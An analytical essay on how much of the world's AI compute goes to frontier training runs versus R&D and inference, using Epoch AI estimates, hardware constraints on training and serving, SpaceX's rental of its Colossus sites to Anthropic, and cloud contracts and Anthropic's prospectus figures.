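Estimating what share of the world's compute these activities use also requires knowing how much compute the labs have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates this for five American developers, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta's frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It counts the compute available to each lab for R&D and inference, regardless of who owns the chips.

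| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a partly disclosed division of them |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A power estimate from OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and analysts' guesses about their use |
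| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at two large sites |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a measure of theoretical speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the measure compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores differences in memory and doesn't show how busy the chips are.

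OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched the mix of models Nvidia was selling. It also estimated the total from OpenAI's cloud spending and rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods used different inputs and gave nearly the same answer, so this estimate is fairly solid.

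The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it relies on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. However, Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, while its capacity in the memo was about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, which could explain the gap. The known size of Amazon's data centers for Anthropic also supports a total of more than a million.

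To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI started with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and estimated that 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers, and some of the other half goes to advertising and search. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall. Its estimate that about half of Meta's running chips went to the company's frontier lab is similarly rough. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are so wide mainly because Epoch AI guessed how each company divides its chips.

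### What the rest of the world's compute does

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it to others, so ownership is a poor guide to use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world total.

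That total is uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some chips were still in transit or waiting for installation. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, but chipmakers sometimes record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware. Three months therefore seems a reasonable middle assumption, which implies that the five labs used about 38% of running compute.

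That leaves nearly 10 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. Epoch AI doesn't give a full breakdown, but it estimates some of the uses in its model of each company. Meta used about 0.8 million for its core business, mainly for the recommender systems that choose which posts and ads people see. Google used about 0.7 million for internal work outside DeepMind. Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to serve OpenAI's models through its own products.

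Nearly 8 million remain, about half of the world's running AI compute. Epoch AI suggests likely users include smaller developers of language models and companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Image and video generation, biology and robotics also need compute. Microsoft and Amazon also have frontier AI teams, but Epoch AI knows little about how much compute those teams use.

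Some of the compute used outside the five labs goes to training rather than inference. Meta, for example, trains large recommender models on thousands of chips. If a bigger recommender model brings in more advertising revenue, buying chips to train it is also a bet on scale, but not on the kind of model people usually mean when they ask whether AI progress will continue.

### The share that goes to final training runs

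From these estimates, one can roughly calculate the share of the world's AI compute that goes to final training runs at the frontier. This is the product of the five labs' share of world compute, the share of their compute that goes to R&D, and the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs. Even if half of the labs' compute goes to R&D and final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of that half, the result depends on which estimate of total world compute one uses.

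| World total at the end of 2025 | Five labs | Their R&D | Their final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million sold | 31% | 15% | 1.5–3.5% |
| 16 million running (three-month delay) | 38% | 19% | 1.8–4.3% |
| 12 million running (six-month delay) | 47% | 24% | 2.3–5.3% |

The second row is better than the first, which compares the labs' running chips with all chips sold worldwide. The third row assumes a longer delay, which would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running, so the labs' total falls from 6.1 million to about 5.6 million. Without this correction, dividing 6.1 million by 12 million would give 51%.

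The assumption that labs use half of their compute for R&D may be slightly low. Anthropic's share was about 60%, and Epoch AI finds weak evidence in Alphabet's accounts that DeepMind used around 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D. If we use these two figures and still assume half for Meta and SpaceXAI, frontier R&D accounts for about 21% of the 16 million, and final training runs account for 2% to 5%.

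The dates also don't match perfectly, since the labs' compute is for December 2025 and the final-run shares cover spending from 2024 to September 2025. OpenAI is the only one of the five labs with a final-run share, and that share is for 2024. It may have fallen since, because Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had spent the same $500 million on final runs in 2025 as in 2024, those runs would have taken only about 6% of its R&D compute. A very large final run in 2026 could push the share back up.

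If all five labs were at the top of their intervals, they would have used about 8.8 million H100-equivalents, or 55% of the world total of 16 million. Even then, if half of the labs' compute went to R&D, final runs would account for no more than about 6% of the world total. The conclusion that final runs take a small share therefore doesn't depend on the precise estimates.

But capex pays for new capacity, and the five labs' share of that seems to be larger than their share of the total. Epoch AI's estimates for the five labs at the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so they added about 4.7 million in 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled that year. If the number of running chips also tripled, it rose by about 10.7 million, and the five labs accounted for around 44% of the increase.

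OpenAI and Anthropic may continue to gain share of world compute. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. New data centers would then depend much more directly on these two companies' plans, although much of the capacity could still go to inference.

### Whether experiments count as a bet on scaling

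Counting only final runs probably understates how much compute labs use because they expect scaling to work. Labs test ideas in smaller runs before committing to a very large one, and many of those tests would be pointless if they didn't expect the large run to work. Epoch AI's final-run estimates also exclude models that a company trains but never releases. For example, Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 32,000 H100s and was the largest training run the company disclosed in 2025. This method would count its cost as other R&D, even though Meta was clearly betting on scale.

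Total R&D compute, by contrast, overstates the bet on capability scaling. It includes work on better algorithms and training data, which a lab might pursue even more urgently if larger runs had stopped helping. It also includes work on making models cheaper to run, which supports a bet on inference demand. A lab that trained a small model for longer because it expected heavy use, as in the calculations by Sardana and colleagues, would also report the extra compute as training.

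The better measure depends on the claim. For the claim that larger pretraining runs will keep producing more valuable models, the relevant compute is the final runs plus the experiments that prepare for them. That would be between about 2% and 21% of the world total, and no lab publishes enough detail to narrow the range. For the broader claim that more training compute of any kind will keep producing more valuable models, most R&D compute is relevant, so the share is probably closer to the top of the range. Even then, roughly four-fifths of the AI compute running at the end of 2025 was used for work other than frontier R&D.

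The shares describe what the chips were doing, and their owners may have bought them for other reasons. For example, a company may build a site for training and rent it out for something else until its next model is ready. The capability bet may therefore be more than a fifth of the spending.

### Forecasts of a shift to inference

Some widely repeated forecasts put inference's share of compute much higher than estimates for individual labs do. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that inference would use about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from half in 2025. At the CES trade show in January 2026, a hardware executive said inference would account for 80% of AI spending in the future.

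One number measures inference's share of spending, and the other measures its share of compute. The share of spending can be larger because each operation costs more in inference than in training. Both numbers cover the whole market, including companies that never train a model, while the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic cover only those companies' budgets.

Both forecasters stand to gain from a shift to inference. Only a few companies buy clusters to train frontier models, but almost any business could buy servers to run one, so a hardware maker has far more potential customers for inference. Deloitte sells advice to businesses adopting AI, so wider use would bring it more work. These interests are a reason to compare the forecasts with other evidence.

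Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check on whether inference could account for two-thirds or 80% of the world's running compute. If the five labs use 38% of that compute and half of their use is inference, their inference makes up 19% of the world total. For inference to reach two-thirds worldwide, about 77% of everyone else's compute would have to be inference. That seems plausible, since most businesses use models that others have trained. For inference to reach 80%, about 99% of everyone else's compute would have to be inference, which is hard to believe when companies such as Meta train their own recommender systems. The 80% figure is therefore almost certainly too high for compute use at the end of 2025, though it could prove right for spending in later years.

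The share of compute that goes to inference also depends on how inference is defined. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts, and Denain and Wu describe it as inference-heavy. Generating synthetic training data also requires running a model. Suppose a lab uses half of its compute to serve users and half for R&D, and half of the R&D compute goes to generating attempts and data. Inference then takes 50% of the lab's compute if only work for users counts, and 75% if all model output counts. A chipmaker might reasonably prefer the broader definition, because both kinds of work run on similar hardware. The narrower definition is more useful for judging whether a lab is making a capability bet.

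More recent figures suggest that inference's share is growing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had $11.6 billion of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that inference cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, inference would have cost $7 billion in the second quarter, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so it must have become cheaper relative to revenue. But inference would have stayed at 40% of Anthropic's compute spending only if its cost had fallen to 19 cents per dollar of revenue. If the cost fell only to 32 cents, inference made up about two-thirds of the spending, the share Deloitte predicted for the whole market.

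## What the chips and sites are suited to

Large training runs and everyday use of the models place different demands on hardware, so a company's choice of chips and sites can hint at its plans for them. The hint is useful only if those chips and sites would be a poor buy for any other purpose.

### Why a large training run needs one network

A frontier training run requires far more arithmetic than a small group of chips could finish in a useful time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 25% utilization, would need about 556 million hours to do this, so finishing in 100 days would require roughly 230,000 such chips.

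Memory is another reason to join chips together. During training, developers commonly store about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, the latest proposed change to it and running averages of past changes. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes. Nvidia's GB200 rack, which joins 72 chips, has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so the model wouldn't fit in one rack even without the extra memory needed to process text.

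Developers usually split the model across a group of chips and then run many such groups, each with its own full copy. A training step goes as follows:

1. Each group reads a different batch of text and predicts the next token at every position.
2. Each group calculates from its errors how much to raise or lower every parameter.
3. The groups average their proposed changes.
4. Each group applies the averaged change, so that all the copies stay identical.

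The network is so important because the groups have to average their proposed changes at every step. At two bytes per parameter, the changes to a trillion-parameter model come to 2 terabytes. A single 400-gigabit-per-second link would take 40 seconds to carry this, while a thousand links sharing the load would take 0.04 seconds. No group can begin the next step until the average is ready, so one slow link or broken chip can leave thousands of other chips idle.

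### Why serving can use smaller sites

Users' requests don't depend on one another, so an operator can put a copy of a model in each of many racks, even in different cities, and the racks never need to exchange data.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out what limits a single rack, using the example of a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The rack first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and saves its intermediate results in the KV cache. It then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). At four bits per parameter, the model occupies 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second to the processors, so reading the model once takes just under 0.9 milliseconds.

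During prefill, the rack reads the model once for thousands of tokens, so processor speed limits how fast it runs. During decoding, it has to read the model again for every new token, so a 1,000-token answer takes at least 0.87 seconds. More memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors, would shorten that time, but faster processors wouldn't.

The operator can spread the cost of each reading over many users by writing their answers in parallel. Epoch AI's formulas give these theoretical times for prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000:

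| Users served together | Time to process prompts | Time to write answers | Output of the whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 seconds | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 tokens per second |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 0.92 seconds | 98,000 tokens per second |
| 800 | 0.8 seconds | 1.27 seconds | 387,000 tokens per second |

Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs and concluded that, in practice, systems reach about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

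AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, put more strain on memory. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from real coding sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Most of the input is earlier conversation that the system can fetch from its cache instead of processing again. On Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a cache of that length occupies about 5 gigabytes, and the rack must reread it for every token it writes. With about 100 agents running, the rack would spend as much time reading their caches as reading the model. With ordinary 8,000-token prompts, that would take more than 1,700 users.

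Response time also matters in serving, because someone is usually waiting. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, which limits how many people a rack can serve at once. Distance from users usually adds little to the wait. A signal in optical fiber covers 2,000 kilometers in about 10 milliseconds, while a 1,000-token answer at 35 tokens per second takes 29 seconds. Distance matters more for voice conversations and for agents that exchange many short messages with a customer's own computers.

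Serving also benefits from fast links. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis tests on the forum SemiWiki, Nvidia's 72-chip racks owe much of their advantage to their internal connections, which let the chips share the work of reading a large model. A fast network alone is therefore not a sign of training. The number of chips on it is more informative, since a rack or a few racks can serve a model, but a frontier pretraining run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

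### Reinforcement learning uses both

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, when the model attempts tasks, and training, when the developer updates it. The attempts need memory bandwidth, and for long tasks they can take up most of the computing time.

The machines that generate attempts can be far from the machines that update the model. They send back text, which uses little of the network's capacity, and occasionally receive a new version of the model. At 500 gigabytes, a trillion-parameter model takes 40 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. The generating machines can keep working with a slightly outdated version during the transfer, whereas standard pretraining needs a transfer at every step.

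So a company could buy inference hardware, place it at scattered sites and use it to make better models. That purchase would be evidence against a bet on ever larger pretraining runs, but it would fit a bet on training compute in general.

### Chips sold for inference

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that training and inference need different hardware, citing Amazon's Trainium chips for training and Inferentia chips for inference. But Amazon now sells Trainium for inference too, despite its name, so an order for Trainium chips could be for either use.

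Microsoft's Maia 200 is good evidence that the company expects to run models a great deal, but not that it expects to run them mainly for customers. Microsoft introduced it in January 2026 as a chip built for inference, which a company that expected to do only pretraining would have little reason to want. Microsoft also said that its own model developers would use the chip for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data.

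Google introduced its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, in 2025 as a chip for the "age of inference", but it also offers Ironwood for large-scale training and connects thousands of the chips in a single system. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Those chips provide as much compute as 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Because the same chips can be used for both training and inference, the shipments show how much compute Google and its customers want but very little about what they want it for.

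Nvidia sells much the same racks to developers who train models and companies that serve them, but its marketing has moved toward inference. It promotes its GB300 racks with a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that counts how many coding agents a system can support per megawatt of power at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports up to 20 times the performance of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, on this measure. Nvidia presumably advertises the result because some buyers care about serving agents cheaply, but a lab that wanted only to train models would also have good reason to buy the newest racks.

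A highly specialized chip would reveal more about what its owner is betting on, but it would also be riskier to own. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that inference tasks differ widely in how much memory and bandwidth they need for each unit of computing. A chatbot with short prompts and an agent operating a computer may need different machines, and so may prefill and decoding within the same request. The paper therefore recommends a mix of hardware. A company that filled a site with chips for one kind of inference would be betting on demand for that kind, and on model designs staying much as they are.

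Flexibility also depends on the customer's software. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns its work to Trainium chips, TPUs, or Nvidia or AMD processors, whichever suit the work best. Anthropic could therefore use a site full of TPUs in place of other capacity, but most other tenants might not be able to. A smaller customer that had written its programs for Nvidia's chips, for example, might find the site much harder to use.

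### Inference capacity is growing faster than compute

H100-equivalents don't measure memory, so they can be a poor guide to inference capacity. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 1.5 times the rated four-bit speed of the GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth, so its extra speed wouldn't help when bandwidth is the bottleneck. Other new designs improve memory more than arithmetic speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed does.

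Epoch AI built a new measure, the Inference Performance Index, to account for this. The index compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in eight-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

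The ratio of the two figures implies that each unit of rated compute could do about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. An estimate of serving capacity based on H100-equivalents alone would miss that improvement. Inference capacity also outgrew compute by more than Epoch AI had projected in May from separate hardware trends. It had expected inference capacity for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with compute, even though memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold. The two estimates use different methods and mixes of chips, so the difference between 3.4 and 4.6 doesn't necessarily mean that growth sped up.

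The finding fits an inference bet well, because chipmakers and customers who expected agents to become a major source of revenue would favor designs with better memory and faster links. But reinforcement learning benefits from the same improvements, and buyers can only choose among the chips on sale. The 4.6-fold growth is in what the machines could do if their owners used them all for agents, though owners could equally use the new racks for pretraining.

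### Linked sites and very large campuses

A connection that lets distant data centers work on one training job is harder to explain by inference demand. Microsoft built such a connection between Fairwater 2, near Atlanta, and other sites. With the ordinary training method, the sites would have to combine their proposed changes to the model at every step. For a trillion-parameter model, moving 2 terabytes over a 10-terabit-per-second connection would take 1.6 seconds. Distance would add only about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometers, so the transfer time depends mostly on the connection's capacity. Researchers have also developed methods that combine changes less often, which need less capacity but can make training less effective.

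Neither serving nor generating attempts for reinforcement learning needs a high-capacity link between sites. Of the purchases considered here, such a link is the clearest sign that a company wants to be able to do very large training runs, but it doesn't show that the company expects those runs to pay off. Microsoft plans to use Fairwater 2 for inference later, and a company might pay for the link only to keep the option of doing large runs.

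The link is also only a small part of what a company has at risk. Suppose the networks joining buildings and sites made up a tenth of the $38 billion cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center. If large training runs stopped being worthwhile, the owner would have $3.8 billion of equipment that no other work required. It could still use the other $34.2 billion worth, though perhaps at lower prices. The whole site might therefore look like a capability bet even though only a tenth of its cost depended on large training runs.

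Very large campuses are weaker evidence. The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest known AI data center when Epoch AI estimated its power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts, its compute at 700,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $35 billion. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed and utilization, a cluster of that size would need about a month to do as much computation as Grok 4's training used. Few buyers would need so much compute in one place just to serve a model. But a company might choose one large campus over ten small ones because it could negotiate a single power supply, hire one construction workforce and maintain everything at one site.

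The building and its power connection are even weaker evidence of the owner's plans. Andy Jassy expects an Amazon data center to house five or six generations of servers, so the first servers are little guide to the last. An owner could fill a campus with training clusters this year and with inference racks in 2032, using the same power lines. Specialized chips lose their value sooner if a forecast is wrong, but they also wear out or become obsolete sooner, which limits how long the mistake affects the owner.

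### SpaceX rents out its training sites

The Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, are a test of whether an owner can find another use for a training site. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built them to train its Grok models. By November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own AI business. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. More deals followed, and by October Anthropic had arranged access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 on Nvidia processors that SpaceX owns, Forlini reports. Google has also become a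 tenant, and Epoch AI says SpaceX has overhauled its business model to rent out capacity.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic was getting in the first deal. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* describes it as full access to Colossus 1, which Aesop Academy (2026) puts at about 300 megawatts and 220,000 processors. If the fee covered only those processors, it would come to about $7.80 per chip-hour, far above the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed for H100s when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5. The prospectus says the agreements cover capacity at both Colossus and Colossus 2, which explains most of the price difference. A shortage of compute may also have pushed up the price.

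SpaceX was still training its own models when it took on Anthropic as a tenant. In the same passage of the prospectus, it reported that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. But it evidently had capacity that was worth more rented to Anthropic than used for its own models. The Deep Dive compares the rent with the AI division's operating loss of $2.469 billion in a single quarter. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX could have decided to rent out part of its capacity for the money, even if it was as confident in scaling as when it built the sites.

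A new tenant also doesn't necessarily mean a new use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) says only that the compute will support Anthropic's Claude software, which could mean serving Claude, training its successors or both. If Anthropic is training models on the processors, Colossus is still being used as xAI intended, and Anthropic has taken over the bet on capability scaling. If Anthropic is serving customers, the deal is direct evidence that a cluster designed for training can earn money from inference.

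The rental gives SpaceX some protection if its own models fail to attract customers, but much less than the headline figures suggest. At the full fee, Anthropic's 90-day notice period covers about $3.75 billion, or roughly 8% of the nearly $45 billion it would pay over three years. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* notes that Google's contract has the same notice period, and that both contracts depended on capacity SpaceX still had to build by a September 30 deadline. Anthropic was also arranging capacity elsewhere. However, the short notice also helps SpaceX, which can take back the processors if it wants them for a larger Grok run.

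An owner whose model falls behind can rent its site to more successful rivals, as SpaceX did when other labs were short of compute. But if larger training runs no longer paid off for any lab, many owners would seek tenants at once, and those tenants would need training clusters much less. Rents would then depend on how much inference people were willing to pay for, so an owner who counted on renting out a failed training site would be betting on inference demand.

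## What contracts and accounts show about who is paying

SpaceX's tenants can leave on 90 days' notice, but most of the labs' other large contracts with cloud companies are much harder to leave. The terms of those contracts help show which company would lose money if a forecast about AI proved wrong, and it is often not the company that owns the data center.

### Backlog and take-or-pay contracts

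When a customer signs a contract for computing capacity, the supplier adds the promised revenue to its backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations. If a lab agrees to pay $10 billion in equal installments over five years, the supplier's backlog rises by $10 billion at once. It then falls by $500 million a quarter as the supplier delivers the capacity and records the revenue. Under US accounting rules, a supplier generally counts only payments that the customer can't avoid. A contract that the customer can end without penalty on 90 days' notice therefore adds only about 90 days of payments to the backlog, regardless of the contract's announced value.

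Anthropic has three very large take-or-pay contracts, which oblige it to pay for capacity even if the capacity goes unused. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out their terms, based on the company's IPO prospectus.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If it spends less than the minimum, it pays Google the difference |
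| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays any shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel for a breach, or cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitment alone equals about 19% of that. OpenAI has also committed to several gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, so the two labs' combined share is probably much higher.

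Other cloud companies have depended even more on a single lab. Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion at the end of 2025 and told investors that about 45% of it came from OpenAI. Oracle reported a backlog of $523 billion a month earlier. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's contract with Oracle was worth about $300 billion over five years, which would be more than half of Oracle's backlog if the backlog included the full amount. Google Cloud's backlog was $240 billion at the end of 2025, before Anthropic signed its current contract with Google in March 2026.

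Much of the backlog at these companies comes from two labs, so a large backlog is mainly evidence of what those labs expect, rather than of thousands of businesses independently deciding they need AI.

Backlog also commits the supplier to build. Anthropic pays Microsoft nothing for a block of capacity until Microsoft delivers it, and can cancel the block if it never arrives. Some of this year's capex therefore pays for capacity that cloud companies promised in 2025 or earlier. A company that has since lost confidence in AI would still have reason to finish building it.

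### What cloud companies have promised to buy

A purchase commitment, the reverse of backlog, is money that a company has agreed to pay its suppliers for things they haven't yet delivered. It doesn't count as capex until the equipment arrives. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's finance chief telling investors that the company had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter of 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't begun and other obligations.

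The $924 billion is more than four and a half times what Alphabet expects to spend on capex in 2026. At the third quarter's rate, Alphabet's operations would take about five and a half years to generate that much cash. The agreements cover technical infrastructure, inventory, leases and energy. The inventory includes TPU systems that Alphabet will sell to other companies, so not all of the total will go toward Alphabet's own data centers.

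These commitments are better evidence of long-term confidence than a single year's capex, because they bind Alphabet for several years. But a buyer that feared a shortage of memory chips or electricity would also sign early, even if it was unsure how much it would need. The same memory and power can support either training or inference, so the total doesn't show which one Alphabet expects to need.

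The capex totals also exclude other obligations. According to Sean, Amazon had $165 billion of leases that hadn't started. Fitzgerald describes data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion to build, in which Meta will own 20% and pay 20% of the cost. Other investors will pay the remaining nearly $33 billion, and Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

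### One dollar in two sets of accounts

Suppose Anthropic agrees to pay Amazon for servers. In simplified form, one dollar of that contract passes through the two companies' accounts as follows.

| Event | Anthropic's accounts | Amazon's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic signs the contract | Purchase commitment | Backlog |
| Amazon orders and installs the servers | No change | Purchase commitment, then capex |
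| Anthropic trains a new model on them | Research expense | Revenue |
| Or Anthropic answers customers' requests on them | Cost of revenue | Revenue |

Amazon reports what Anthropic pays for servers as cloud revenue, whether Anthropic uses them to train a model or to serve customers. If Anthropic uses them for training, the spending is part of a bet on capability, but an analyst may still cite the revenue as proof of demand for AI. The company that makes the servers' memory chips will report strong demand too. One lab's decision to train a larger model can therefore produce several signs of demand at other companies.

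Adding the figures together would also count some money more than once, because Anthropic's commitments, Amazon's backlog and Amazon's capex all include amounts for the same machines.

Amazon is betting on Anthropic's ability to pay. A cloud company making this kind of bet can ignore whether scaling will continue only if its customer could survive on its existing models. Suppose an AI lab is certain to pay if scaling continues and has a 70% chance of paying if it stalls. A cloud company that gives scaling a 50% chance of continuing would put the probability of payment at 85%. One that gives it a 20% chance would put the probability at 76%, and might well sign the same contract. But if the lab had only a 10% chance of paying after a stall, the two estimates would be 55% and 28%.

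### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 and later amended, gives the most detailed public view of a frontier lab's finances. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure and had $11.6 billion of revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

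The trend reversed in the third quarter, when compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, but compute spending rose 77% to $9.9 billion. An operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also cited $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Lower prices and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third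 quarter*).

Short-term capacity made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. A company that pays extra for capacity it can use immediately clearly thinks it is short of compute. The shortage could be in serving customers or in training the next model. The ratio of revenue to compute doesn't show which, because the compute figure, as Sacra notes, includes spending beyond serving customers.

The cost of revenue in Anthropic's prospectus, meaning the expense the company assigns to what it sold, partly shows how much of its compute spending goes to serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for the same six months. If all of the $2.4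 billion was for compute, serving customers took about 27% of that total and cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

That share is lower than the 40% in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, even though revenue was 14 times as high as in the first half of that year. It is therefore unlikely that paying customers' requests used two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. But the other $6.5 billion wasn't necessarily all for R&D. Some of it may have gone to running Claude for free users and Anthropic's own staff. Kahn also describes $9.7 billion as compute and infrastructure spending on R&D, which can't be right because the whole compute bill was smaller. The figure probably includes salaries and other research costs.

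On these numbers, the third quarter looks more like a capability bet than an effort to meet customer demand. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion. At 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving the additional sales would have cost about $800 million, but compute spending rose by $4.3 billion. Higher prices explain some of the difference. If short-term compute cost twice as much as compute under long contracts, the premium was $2.5 billion. That would leave about $1 billion for more research, more free use or more work per paid request. The estimate is rough because the cost of serving may have changed during the summer and Anthropic had probably bought some short-term capacity earlier.

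Anthropic's stated plans also point toward a capability bet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would do more and more of the work of improving AI. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The first amendment to the S-1 added a warning that AI may soon speed up AI progress dramatically. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, explains that the threshold is one year of progress equal to two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic hadn't concluded that any existing model had reached it.

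This plan needs a lot of compute for research, but not necessarily ever larger pretraining runs. The prospectus also supports a bet on inference demand. Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to exceed supply, with available compute as the main limit, according to a Reuters report on a confidential draft, carried by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

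News reports have put Anthropic's future compute spending at between $475 billion and about $900 billion. The figures differ mostly because the reports include different contracts, and partly because some contracts grew between September and November. The reported amounts fit together as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Supplier | Draft that Reuters saw in September | October prospectus |
|---|---|---|
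| Google, cloud capacity | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| SpaceX | 84.5 | 120.5 |
| Broadcom, leases of TPU systems | 161.2 | about 161 |
| AMD | at least 20 | not in this total |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | not in this total | about 85 |
| Total | about 518 | about 636 |

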